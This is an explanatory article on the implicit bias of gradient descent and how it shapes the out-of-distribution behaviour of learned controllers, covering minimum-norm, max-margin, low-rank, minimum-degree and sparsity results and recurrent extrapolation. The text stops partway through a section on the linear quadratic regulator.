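# How the implicit bias of gradient descent shapes the behaviour of learned controllers and policies outside their training data

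## What is implicit bias, and why does it matter for a controller?

In machine learning, implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, even though the training objective does not favour them. (It is unrelated to implicit bias in psychology, which means unconscious prejudice.) Researchers took up the idea to explain why many neural networks do well on new examples despite being overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable numbers, or parameters, than they need to fit their training examples. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most of the parameter settings that fit the training examples do badly on new ones, yet training usually ends at settings that do well. The objective scores all these settings alike, so the training procedure must be at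 least part of the explanation.

Most of the theory concerns prediction, such as labelling images, but the same question arises for machines that act. A robot's training data rarely specifies what the robot should do in every situation, and the training procedure determines what it does in the others.

### Controllers, policies and the loop they act in

A controller is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat, for example, reads a temperature and switches a heater. Engineers use the word for physical systems. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a numerical score of its own behaviour, such a rule is usually called a "policy". Control and reinforcement learning study much the same problem, and *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) treats them as equivalent in their broadest form.

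A controller works in a loop. At each moment the system is in some state, for instance the position and speed of a cart. The controller reads the state and produces an action, here a push. The state and the action together determine the next state, which the controller reads in its turn. In the simplest mathematical version the state is a list of numbers x, the action is a list of numbers u, and the next state is

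x′ = A x + B u,

where the matrices A and B describe the physics. A linear controller computes its action as u = K x, and the entries of the matrix K are its adjustable parameters. Designers score a run by adding up a cost over all its steps, say the squared distance of the cart from its target. A reward is the same thing with the sign reversed: training lowers costs and raises rewards.

Gradient descent is the standard way to adjust the parameters. The gradient of the cost is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. At each step, the algorithm moves every parameter downhill by its slope times a chosen step size. Policy gradient applies this procedure to a controller or policy, following the gradient of the total cost or reward with respect to the policy's parameters. Software can compute this gradient directly when the system's equations are available. Otherwise, algorithms estimate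 it from sampled runs.

How well a learned controller works on new inputs depends on how those inputs differ from the training data. Suppose engineers train a drone to return to a fixed point, starting it each time at a random place within a metre of that point. A new start within that metre comes from the training distribution, but a start ten metres away, or in a tumble, does not. Out-of-distribution generalisation means good performance on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training inputs. Extrapolation is the more specific case in which the inputs lie in directions or ranges absent from training. Razin and colleagues point out that real training often uses only a few starting states, while a controller in service will probably meet states well beyond them.

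### One equation, two unknowns

A training problem is underdetermined when several different solutions solve it equally well. The smallest example has one training example and two parameters. A model multiplies two input numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct output 5, so a perfect fit requires

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

The weights (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) all satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, as does every other point on that line. The models with these four weights give the same output on the training example, but on the input (2, −1) they give 10, 5, 0 and −5.

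Gradient descent ends at one of the weight pairs that fit the data, and we can work out which. The current error is e = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, and the loss is e². The slopes of the loss with respect to the two weights are 2e and 4e, so the gradient is 2e times (1, 2), which is always a multiple of the training input. If the weights start at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.05, the error is −5 and the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The error is then −2.5, and the next step moves them to (0.75, 1.5). The error halves at each step, and the weights move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). They converge to (1, 2) because it is the only point on that line that fits the data.

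That point is also the shortest solution. Every other solution is (1, 2) plus some multiple t of (2, −1), a direction at right angles to (1, 2), so by Pythagoras its squared length is 5 + 5t², which is smallest when t = 0. The solution whose parameters have the smallest Euclidean length among all that fit the data is called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent finds it because of where the algorithm starts and the directions in which it can move, even though the loss includes no penalty on length.

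The argument carries over to any number of weights and examples, as *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows. The gradient for a linear model is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can only reach weights that equal the starting weights plus such a sum. If the weights start at zero, these reachable weights are the span of the inputs. Exactly one of them fits the data perfectly, and it is the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. With a start at zero, it is therefore the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Training on random subsets of the examples or using a different step size leads to the same solution, provided the procedure still converges to a perfect fit.

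For an input at right angles to everything in the training data, such as (2, −1), the trained model outputs 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The output was zero at the first step and stayed zero throughout training, because no update changed the weights in that direction. For a mixed input, only the part along the data affects the output. For example, (3, 1) is the sum of (1, 2) and (2, −1), and the model returns 5, the same as for (1, 2) alone. Distance from the training data does not cause this problem by itself. The input (10, 20) is far outside the training range but lies along a direction the data covered, so the model scales its answer up to 50.

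Whether zero is a good answer depends on the true rule. If that rule is (1, 2), the model is right everywhere. If it is (3, 1), the model is off by 5 on the input (2, −1), and more training on the same example will not reduce the error. A controller that outputs zero does nothing, which is harmless in some unfamiliar states and disastrous in others.

### Margins and rank

Other models and losses have other defaults. In two-class classification, the model's output only has to be positive for one class and negative for the other. If a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, the usual loss, the logistic loss, has no minimum, because once every example is on the correct side, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further. Under gradient descent the weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction, which alone determines the boundary, converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues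 (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that it converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is largest.

This happens because of the shape of the loss, under which a correctly classified example with score u contributes roughly e^(−u) to the gradient. If one example scores 10 and another 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much, and the disparity widens as the weights grow. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary have any influence, and the direction of the weights settles into a combination of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, notes that maximum margin picks out one perfect classifier among infinitely many, just as minimum norm picks out one solution in regression.

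Unlike in regression, the starting point does not affect the final direction of the weights, because they grow without limit and swamp it. Convergence to that direction is extremely slow. After t steps the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why training can still help after a perfect fit, and they illustrate it with an image-recognition network trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000. Most of that gain had come by epoch 400, when the network still made a few training errors. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with no training errors left, the held-out error fell only from 8.92% to 8.9%. The theorem is about linear models, so the network is at best a loose illustration of it.

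The result also has limits. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that it fails for losses whose tails fall off too slowly. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each parameter, reached zero training error at a different boundary. Their proof for gradient descent needs a small enough step size, but later work covers any constant step size under additional assumptions, according to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026). Vardi describes a weaker theorem for a broad class of nonlinear networks. The parameters converge in direction to a point that meets the necessary conditions for maximum margin, but the margin there is not guaranteed to be the largest.

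A third classical result concerns matrices. The rank of a matrix is, loosely, the number of independent patterns needed to build it. A table of film ratings has low rank if a handful of tastes explains everyone's scores. If an algorithm has to fill in such a table from only some of its entries, many very different tables fit the known entries. One approach, deep matrix factorisation, writes the unknown matrix as a product of several matrices, W = W_N ⋯ W₁, and runs gradient descent on the factors. This amounts to training a neural network of depth N with the nonlinear parts removed. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) reported that with two factors, small steps and a start near zero, gradient descent tends towards matrices with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the strengths of a matrix's patterns, and a common stand-in for rank), even though nothing restricts the rank.

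*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) derives how fast gradient descent changes each pattern in a product of N matrices. With very small steps, a pattern's strength σ (its singular value) changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N) times how steeply the loss falls as σ grows. With one matrix the exponent is zero, so the rate doesn't depend on σ. With two, a pattern of strength 0.01 changes a hundred times more slowly than one of strength 1 for the same slope in the loss, and with three, more than four hundred times more slowly. So when all the patterns start small, a few grow early and fit the data while the others have barely changed. In tests on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, factorisations of depth 3 and 4 recovered the missing entries much better than depth 2 when few entries were observed, and every depth did well when many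 were.

A bias towards low rank is different from a bias towards small norm. Razin and Cohen (2020) showed this in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* with a 2-by-2 matrix whose top-left entry is missing. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, and the bottom-right entry is 0. The usual matrix norms are smallest when the missing entry is 0, but the matrix comes close to rank 1 only when that entry is very large. They proved that, with probability at least one half over the random initialisation, driving the loss to zero sends the missing entry towards infinity, so every norm grows without limit while the effective rank falls towards its minimum.

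This tendency depends on certain conditions and may be temporary. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, study the case where the whole target matrix is visible. In that case, the low-rank phase starts once the model has learned the strong patterns and ends as it learns the weaker ones. Whether the phase occurs at all depends on the gaps between the target's patterns, the size of the initial weights and the step size. Biases can also compete. In a simplified model of a deep classifier, *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) found that training often converged to a low-rank solution even though another solution had a clearly larger margin.

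### What the bias is relative to

"The implicit bias of gradient descent" is therefore shorthand. According to Razin and Cohen, the conventional view is that the bias comes from the optimiser and the model together. The two-weight example shows how much the bias depends on each.

The final weights depend on the initialisation. If the same model starts at (4, −2) instead of (0, 0), its initial output on the training input, the only output we observe, is still zero. But the weights now move parallel to (1, 2) from a different starting point and end at (5, 0).

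The solution gradient descent reaches also depends on parameterisation, the way the model's function depends on its adjustable numbers. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, replaced each weight by a difference of two squares, w = a² − b², and ran gradient descent on the a's and b's, all starting from the same value α. The model can still express exactly the linear functions, and its effective weights still start at zero, but the solution it reaches now depends on α. For very large α it is the minimum-norm solution, as before. As α shrinks towards zero it becomes the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Their formula, applied to the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, gives the last three rows below.

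| Model and start | Weights reached | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights, from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Plain weights, from (4, −2) | (5, 0) | 5 | 10 |
| Squared weights, α very large | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Squared weights, α = 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 5 | −2.1 |
| Squared weights, α close to 0 | (0, 2.5) | 5 | −2.5 |

Neither end of the range is better in general. Woodworth and colleagues consider a problem with d inputs of which only r matter. Training from a tiny start generalises well with on the order of r log d examples, whereas training from a large start needs on the order of d, which can be far more. If every input mattered a little, there would be no sparse rule for training from a tiny start to find. They also show that α must be exponentially small to get near the sparse end, so a practical network may well sit somewhere in between.

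The step size is irrelevant in the plain linear model because the loss surface curves equally at every solution. In most models the curvature varies between solutions, and gradient descent with step size η cannot settle stably where it exceeds 2/η. Larger steps therefore rule out the more sharply curved solutions. Vardi cites a case, close to the squared-weight model, in which large steps lead to the sparse solution and small steps to the minimum-norm one. Even in linear models, the step size can matter under a different algorithm. Gunasekar and colleagues showed, using a single training input, that natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to a chosen geometry, reaches different solutions for different step sizes.

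The implicit bias of nonlinear networks is much harder to characterise. Vardi reports a proof that, even for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise, gradient descent in regression does not always minimise any informative function of the weights. When the weights start at zero, however, the solution's norm is at most twice the minimum. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that ReLU networks trained on sufficiently high-dimensional data do approximately reach a minimum-norm fit, but that fit involves only a subset of the training examples, which depends on the data.

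### Why acting differs from predicting

All of these results assume a fixed set of training inputs, and the algorithm works within the directions those inputs span. But a controller's training inputs are the states it passes through, which depend on the controller itself. With a linear controller, the next state is (A + BK)x, so h steps after starting at x₀ the system is at (A + BK)ʰx₀. Each update to K therefore changes the states used to compute the next update.

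Suppose a cart on a track has a controller with one weight for its position and one for its velocity. Both weights start at zero, and every training run starts with the cart at rest, somewhere off target. Ordinary regression on those starting states would leave the velocity weight at zero, because every input would have zero velocity. Under policy gradient, the controller applies no force in the first run and the cart stays still, so the first update changes only the position weight. In the next run the cart moves, the controller receives states with nonzero velocity, and the velocity weight begins to change, even though no starting state had a component in the velocity direction.

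How far training carries over to unseen states depends on the physics of the system as well as on the algorithm, because some systems move the state in many new directions and others in none. The minimum-norm rule from regression does not always hold for control either. Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradient can converge to a controller that minimises the training cost but does not have the smallest norm among those that do.

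The loop also operates after training. When a controller responds badly to an unfamiliar state, its action helps produce the next state, which may be even less familiar. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it receives next.

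## How do trained networks behave far from their data in ordinary supervised learning?

When a linear model starts from zero weights, gradient descent leaves it with no response in any direction absent from its training data. Nonlinear networks have no such single default. Each known result covers a particular kind of network under particular conditions, and some look contradictory. In one theorem, the output keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, while in experiments on image classifiers it tends towards a constant. None of these results involves a feedback loop, but they matter for control because many learned controllers are networks of these kinds.

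### Straight lines away from the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied ReLU networks on inputs tv that move away from the origin in a fixed direction v as t grows. Their theorem covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss, in the idealised case where the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a certain scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Along every such ray, the trained network's output approaches a straight line whose slope depends on the training data and the direction. The network's slope at distance t differs from this final slope by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/t.

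The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which treats a very wide network as a linear model on a fixed set of features determined by the random starting weights. This works because each weight moves very little during training. Gradient descent then finds the minimum-norm fit in the space of those features, as it does in linear regression. For a two-layer ReLU network, the features come in groups, one for each random vector w with a random offset b. The features in a group are linear functions of the input x when w·x + b is positive, and zero otherwise.

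On the ray, a group is on when t(w·v) + b is positive, that is, when w·v + b/t is positive. As t grows, b/t goes to zero, so whether the group is on comes to depend on the sign of w·v, which doesn't change with t. Once a group has settled as on or off, its features are linear in t, and so is any weighted sum of settled groups. At distance t, a fraction of about 1/t of the groups have yet to settle, which gives the rate.

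Any ReLU network, trained or not, consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear along any ray from the origin. Xu and colleagues found that trained networks do so almost as soon as they leave the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there explained more than 99% of the variation, and this held across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they could extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

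For a controller, this means that the command far outside the training range grows or shrinks in proportion to distance, whatever the task requires there. Suppose a network has learned, from data at speeds up to 10, to supply the thrust that cancels air drag. Drag rises with the square of the speed, so in suitable units the right thrust is 100 at speed 10 and 400 at speed 20. If the network continues at the curve's slope at speed 10, which is 20, it supplies 300 at speed 20 and falls further behind at higher speeds. If the task instead needs a command that levels off, the network overshoots, and its command grows until the motor reaches its limit.

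A ReLU network needs suitable training data to extrapolate even an exactly linear function. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the same idealised setting, a two-layer ReLU network converges to a linear target everywhere as examples accumulate, provided that the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. A linear model needs only as many independent examples as it has inputs, but a ReLU network can have different slopes in opposite directions, so it needs data from both. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training or when some inputs took only one sign. A lane-keeping controller trained only on drifts to the left therefore has no guarantee of responding correctly to drifts to the right.

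The straight lines come from the ReLU units. Networks built from tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolated tanh-shaped targets if the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. Two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers. Designers can also put the nonlinear part of the problem into the inputs. When Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict how bodies move under gravity, it did badly on unseen masses and distances. They then supplied the gravitational terms (mass times displacement, divided by distance cubed) as inputs. This added no information, but the network then had only linear functions to learn and extrapolated better.

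### A drift towards the average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report a different pattern, in which a network's predictions move closer to a single constant as the test inputs become less familiar. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted inputs, such as blurred or noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects, and product reviews by new groups of users. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by how well a small classifier could be trained to tell it apart from the training set.

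That constant was usually close to the optimal constant solution, the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For squared error, this is the average training label. For an ordinary classifier, it is the set of class frequencies, so predictions become less confident as inputs move further from the training data. Networks that predicted both a value and its uncertainty predicted more uncertainty on such inputs, so the effect can't be explained by all outputs shrinking.

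Measurements inside the networks suggest that this happens because each layer's trained weights respond mainly to a few directions. The internal features of familiar inputs lie largely along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with them, so the signal weakens from layer to layer, leaving the contribution of the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the remaining layers produced an output close to the optimal constant.

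Their theory covers only part of this. It applies to deep ReLU networks trained with very small steps on two classes of inputs of bounded length, and it builds on the bias towards large margins and small weights. In a sufficiently deep and wide network, each layer ends up nearly rank one, so it responds mainly to one direction in its input features. If an input's features have little component along that direction at any layer, the network's output is small. They hypothesise that this happens with unfamiliar inputs, and their measurements support the hypothesis. They also show that the final bias term is proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples nearest the boundary. It therefore matches the best constant only if those few examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

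Linear growth and drift to a constant are compatible because they describe different ways an input can leave the training data. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the output is linear along every ray from the origin. If the slope is 1 in a familiar direction and 0.01 in an unfamiliar one, the network hardly responds to an unfamiliar input of ordinary size, but at a distance of 1,000 its output in that direction is 10. The theorem about linear growth is probably the better guide for a controller whose inputs are a few physical quantities, such as speed and angle, which can exceed their training range many times over. The drift to a constant is more relevant to a controller that uses camera images, because pixel values are bounded and unfamiliar images differ in content rather than magnitude.

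The drift also has exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions further from the constant and produced larger internal features than normal digits did. Kang and colleagues also tested a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions drifted to the constant when they blurred the faces, but it predicted higher and higher ages when they added speckled noise. They suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They have no general rule for which shifts produce the drift.

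Where networks do revert to a constant prediction far from their data, the loss determines whether that constant is a safe action. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task in which a system either assigns an image to one of ten classes or abstains. The reward is 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One network predicted the reward of each option. Its best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class (a one-in-ten chance of 1 and a nine-in-ten chance of −4) and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label. It earned about the same reward as the first network on normal images but much less on unfamiliar ones.

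By the same logic, a network trained to predict steering angles with squared error would drift towards the average recorded angle. On most roads that is roughly straight ahead, which is a poor choice on a bend. Kang and colleagues experiment only with single decisions and leave tasks with many steps to later research.

### The lowest-degree rule

Some inputs to a controller are switches that may never change during training. Suppose x₁ is a car's gear, coded 1 for forward and −1 for reverse, and x₂ is 1 or −1 depending on whether the car points too far to one side or the other. The correct steering direction is x₁x₂, because turning the wheel rotates the car the opposite way in reverse. If all training is in forward gear, x₁ is always 1, so the rules x₂ and x₁x₂ give the same output on every training example.

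Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which rule a network learns in such cases. Any function of inputs coded as ±1 is a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. The minimum-degree interpolator is the function that fits the training data with as little weight as possible on the products of highest degree, then on those of the next degree, and so on. There is always exactly one such function, and here it is x₂.

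A learner that picks x₂ is right everywhere if the true function is x₂, as it would be if x₁ had no effect on steering, like a switch for the windscreen wipers. If the true function is x₁x₂, the learner is wrong on every input in the unseen half, where the car is in reverse. The right answer there is −x₂, so each correction the learner makes worsens the heading.

The clearest proof of why gradient descent prefers the lower degree concerns the random features model, a two-layer network in which training changes only the output weights. With d inputs, a product of k of them has a squared coefficient of only about 1/dᵏ in a typical random feature. To produce that product with a coefficient of 1, the output weights need a squared norm of at least order dᵏ. With 15 inputs, x₁x₂ needs a squared norm about 15 times as large as x₂ does. Gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm fit, so it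 favours x₂ when either would fit the data. The theorem holds in the limit of many features and many inputs, for targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs, and only for suitable activation functions. The preference is weaker with ReLU, and with a squaring unit degree 1 has no advantage over degree 2.

In a plain linear model with a bias term, a frozen input and the bias have identical gradients, so if both start at zero they learn equal shares of the constant. Abbe and colleagues prove that in diagonal linear networks with at least two layers, and in two-layer fully connected linear networks under a condition on the starting weights, the frozen input's share goes to zero as the starting weights do. The final bias learns the constant first, while the other parameters are still small. They conjecture the same result for deeper fully connected linear networks.

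The lowest-degree fit can take extreme values outside the data. If the true function is x₁x₂ and training omits only the case where both inputs are −1, the lowest-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1. It is correct in the three training cases, where the outputs are all 1 or −1, but it outputs −3 in the missing case, where the correct answer is 1. In the experiments, an encoder-only Transformer, a network that compares all its inputs with one another, learned very nearly this function when given 13 additional, irrelevant inputs.

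The error can be far larger on harder problems. Abbe and colleagues prove a lower bound on the test loss of the minimum-degree interpolator. When the target is the product of 15 inputs and the training examples have at most six −1s, this bound is about nine million, although the correct answers are all 1 or −1. They offer this as an explanation of why networks trained on short problems of this kind fail on long ones. Ordinary multilayer networks shifted weight from the full product to lower-degree terms as the training examples became shorter, though they follow the minimum-degree rule only loosely.

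In the gear example, every rule that fits the training data and uses only these two inputs has the form (1 − α)x₂ + αx₁x₂, where the leakage α is the share of the higher-degree rule. When x₁ is −1, the output is (1 − 2α)x₂, which equals the right answer multiplied by 2α − 1. So a leakage of 0 gives the opposite of the right answer, 0.5 gives an output of 0, and 1 gives the right answer. Abbe and colleagues measured the leakage for products of two inputs out of 16 in Transformers with a causal mask, which lets each position use information only from earlier ones. The table shows four of their placements of the two inputs, with and without positional embeddings, which tell the network where each input is in the sequence.

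| Inputs in the product | Frozen input | Leakage without positional embeddings | Output as a multiple of the right answer | Leakage with positional embeddings | Output as a multiple of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1st | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.66 |
| 1st and 2nd | 2nd | −0.02 | −1.04 | 0.02 | −0.96 |
| 15th and 16th | 16th | 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.98 |
| 3rd and 9th | 3rd | 0.15 | −0.70 | 0.01 | −0.98 |

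In most placements, the network was almost exactly wrong on the unseen half. In two placements without positional embeddings, its output was close to zero. It did not come close to the right answer in any placement. The encoder-only Transformer, which has no mask, had negligible leakage wherever the inputs were placed. Multilayer ReLU networks leaked noticeably, and large learning rates made them leak more.

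Networks sometimes avoid the lowest-degree rule and get the unseen half right. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a Transformer that learned the logical AND of all its inputs, although the last five never varied in training. A minimum-degree interpolator would ignore those five. The paper's explanation is that AND over all positions is an easier program for a Transformer than AND over some of them. Abbe and colleagues reply that this happens when the target uses all or nearly all of the inputs. They tested a Transformer on a product of four inputs, one of which was held fixed in training. It almost recovered the full product when there were no other inputs, but learned the lower-degree rule instead when they added a few irrelevant ones.

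Most controllers have many inputs that are irrelevant to any one decision, so the usual preference for low-degree functions seems more likely in controllers. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree interpolator never depends on an input that training held fixed. A controller that follows this preference exactly is therefore certain to fail if those inputs matter. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the analysis beyond two-valued inputs and shows that, in a limiting case, terms above the lowest degree that fits the training data disappear from the solution.

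### When does a simple rule transfer?

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) start from a similar puzzle in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A classifier learns to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel is always red. Nothing in the data rules out a classifier that swaps its answers when the pixel is yellow, yet nobody expects a trained classifier to do this. They argue that this is because the natural rule, which ignores the pixel, uses fewer features. They call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n available features.

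Suppose the true rule f is k-sparse, and the learner considers only k-sparse rules. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules on k features, meaning the largest number of examples that such rules can label in every possible way. The theorem requires a number of training examples m of at least

m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. It also has an error of at most ε on every test distribution that agrees with the training distribution on the features that f or h uses. There are at most 2k of these, and the other features may change in any way at all. Searching through many features is cheap, because n enters only through its logarithm: going from a thousand features to a million doubles the k log n term.

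It would not be enough for the training and test distributions to agree only on the features that the true rule uses. Suppose the true rule f is x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule "x₁, flipped whenever x₂ is 1" fits the training data perfectly but is wrong on every input where x₂ is 1. The theorem does not cover this rule, because the rule uses x₂ and the distribution of x₂ has changed. It doesn't cover the gear example either, where the true rule uses the gear and the learned one does not.

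A second version of the theorem allows approximate agreement between training and testing. Suppose every event involving the relevant features that has probability at least ε in testing is at least r times as likely in training as in testing. The required number of examples then grows by a factor of roughly 1/r. If a relevant feature regularly takes values in testing that never occurred in training, r is zero and the guarantee disappears. The theorem therefore covers changes in irrelevant inputs, but not a speed or an angle far outside the training range.

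The guarantee covers every sparse rule that fits, however the learner obtained it, so it also does not show that gradient descent finds such rules. Aaronson and colleagues list explicit algorithms as an open problem for their more general version, in which the rule depends on a few combinations of features. Their experiment imposes sparsity with an explicit penalty on the sum of absolute weights, so it does not test the implicit bias either. They trained a linear classifier on California census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and tested it in Texas. Its accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% with about 102 of a possible 711 nonzero weights and fell to 77.3% with about 702, while accuracy on held-out Californians stayed near 87.5%.

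Gradient descent finds sparse solutions in some models, such as the squared-weight model of Woodworth and colleagues when it starts very close to zero. In other models it finds solutions that are not sparse. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) constructed a classification problem with two kinds of features. Core features determine the label. Background features are independent of the label and at right angles to the core features, so a network doesn't need them to classify correctly. Each background feature has a strength between 0 and 1 in training and a negative strength in testing, while the core features stay the same.

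A two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step, learns the background features anyway because its neurons specialise. A neuron that starts out responding more to one class comes to respond to nearly all examples of that class and almost none of the other. A ReLU neuron learns only from examples that activate it, so its updates then come almost entirely from one class. Every example of that class contains a positive amount of background, and each update adds a little of it to the weights. Examples of the other class would subtract it, but they rarely activate the neuron. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a linear network, both classes affect the weights and the background cancels.

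Despite the contamination, the error on the training distribution goes to zero. When the background turns negative, it lowers the input to every contaminated neuron and can switch the neuron off, which also removes the core features the neuron carries. More training does not bring the error under this shift to zero, even with a standard penalty on large weights. In terms of the sparsity theorem, the learned rule uses features that the true rule does not, and the shift changes those features.

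Zhang and colleagues also looked for the effect in large image models. They trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP, a model of the same design that was trained on a very large set of images and captions and performs well on unusual images. The copies did about as well as CLIP on familiar images. On five test sets of naturally different images based on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary models and CLIP. They did even worse on wildlife photographs from new locations. This is strong evidence that matching a good network on the training inputs does not determine how a network behaves on other inputs.

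The evidence that contamination is the cause is more indirect. The copies' neurons specialise by class, and they respond less selectively to unfamiliar images. When Zhang and colleagues padded images with red pixels unrelated to the label, the colour showed up in the features a deep network learned. They conjecture that training on very diverse data leaves irrelevant features in place but makes the network represent them more linearly, so that they do less damage. For a robot trained in a single laboratory, the risk is that the lighting or floor pattern becomes mixed into features that work well there.

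### Running for longer than in training

Some controllers have a memory. A recurrent network keeps an internal state s, updates it at every step and computes its output from it, and engineers often run such networks for much longer than their training sequences. Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, asked when this works. They studied the linear version,

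new s = A s + B x, output = C s,

where A, B and C are now all learned weights and not the physics of a system. An input from j steps ago affects the current output with weight C Aʲ B. In their main case the correct output is the latest input times a fixed number w*, so the network should ignore everything earlier. With unlimited sequences of length k and independent inputs, the training loss is

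½ (CB − w*)² + ½ [(CAB)² + (CA²B)² + … + (CAᵏ⁻¹B)²].

Training thus controls the response to inputs up to k − 1 steps old, and the loss contains nothing about older ones.

If k is greater than the number d of entries in the state, a network that fits the training sequences perfectly is also correct on longer ones. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, each power of A above the d-th is a linear combination of the d powers before it, so if the first d delayed responses are zero, all later ones are too. If the training sequences are shorter, a network that fits them perfectly can fail badly on longer ones. For example, the state could be a ring of 30 cells whose contents move on by one cell at each step, with inputs entering at the first cell and the output read from the same cell. This network is perfect on sequences of length 5, but at step 31 the first input returns to the first cell and is added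 to the output at full strength.

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that gradient descent avoids such solutions if the weights start out symmetric (A = Aᵀ and B = Cᵀ) and w* is positive. Gradient descent preserves this symmetry. With symmetric weights, the response to an input from j steps ago is a sum of terms u²λʲ, one for each eigenvalue λ of A, where u measures how strongly B points along the matching eigenvector. For j = 2, no term can be negative, so if the sum is zero, every term is zero. Each term then has u = 0 or λ = 0, so it is also zero for every later j. Training on sequences of length 3 is therefore enough to guarantee correct behaviour at any length.

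The guarantee holds only if the loss is exactly zero. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues give an example of symmetric weights with an eigenvalue of 2 and u² = δ, where δ is very small. The training loss is tiny, but the response to an old input doubles with every step. With δ = 0.001, an input from 20 steps ago is multiplied by about 1,000. They show that symmetry and a small loss do not rule out such weights, but not that gradient descent reaches them.

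In practice the bias seems to hold more widely than the proof covers. Linear recurrent networks and two common nonlinear kinds, LSTMs and GRUs, kept working when run for 15 steps after training on sequences of length 5, with the usual random starting weights and the Adam optimiser. This was also true when the correct output depended on earlier inputs. The same networks, when trained with additional, wrong targets for the later steps, still fitted the first five steps but failed afterwards, so the architecture and the short sequences did not by themselves force a solution that keeps working.

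## When does policy gradient handle starting states it never trained on?

In linear regression, training from zero weights leaves the weights at zero in directions absent from the data. A controller's run, however, may start in one direction and later move in several others. Razin and colleagues studied this in the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard textbook problem of control theory. They proved that policy gradient can produce a controller that handles starting states it never trained on, but only if the training runs moved beyond the directions in which they started.

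### The linear quadratic regulator

An LQR problem combines the linear system described earlier with a quadratic cost. If xₕ is the state at step h, a list of D numbers, and uₕ is the control, then

xₕ₊₁ = A xₕ + B uₕ.

Each step adds

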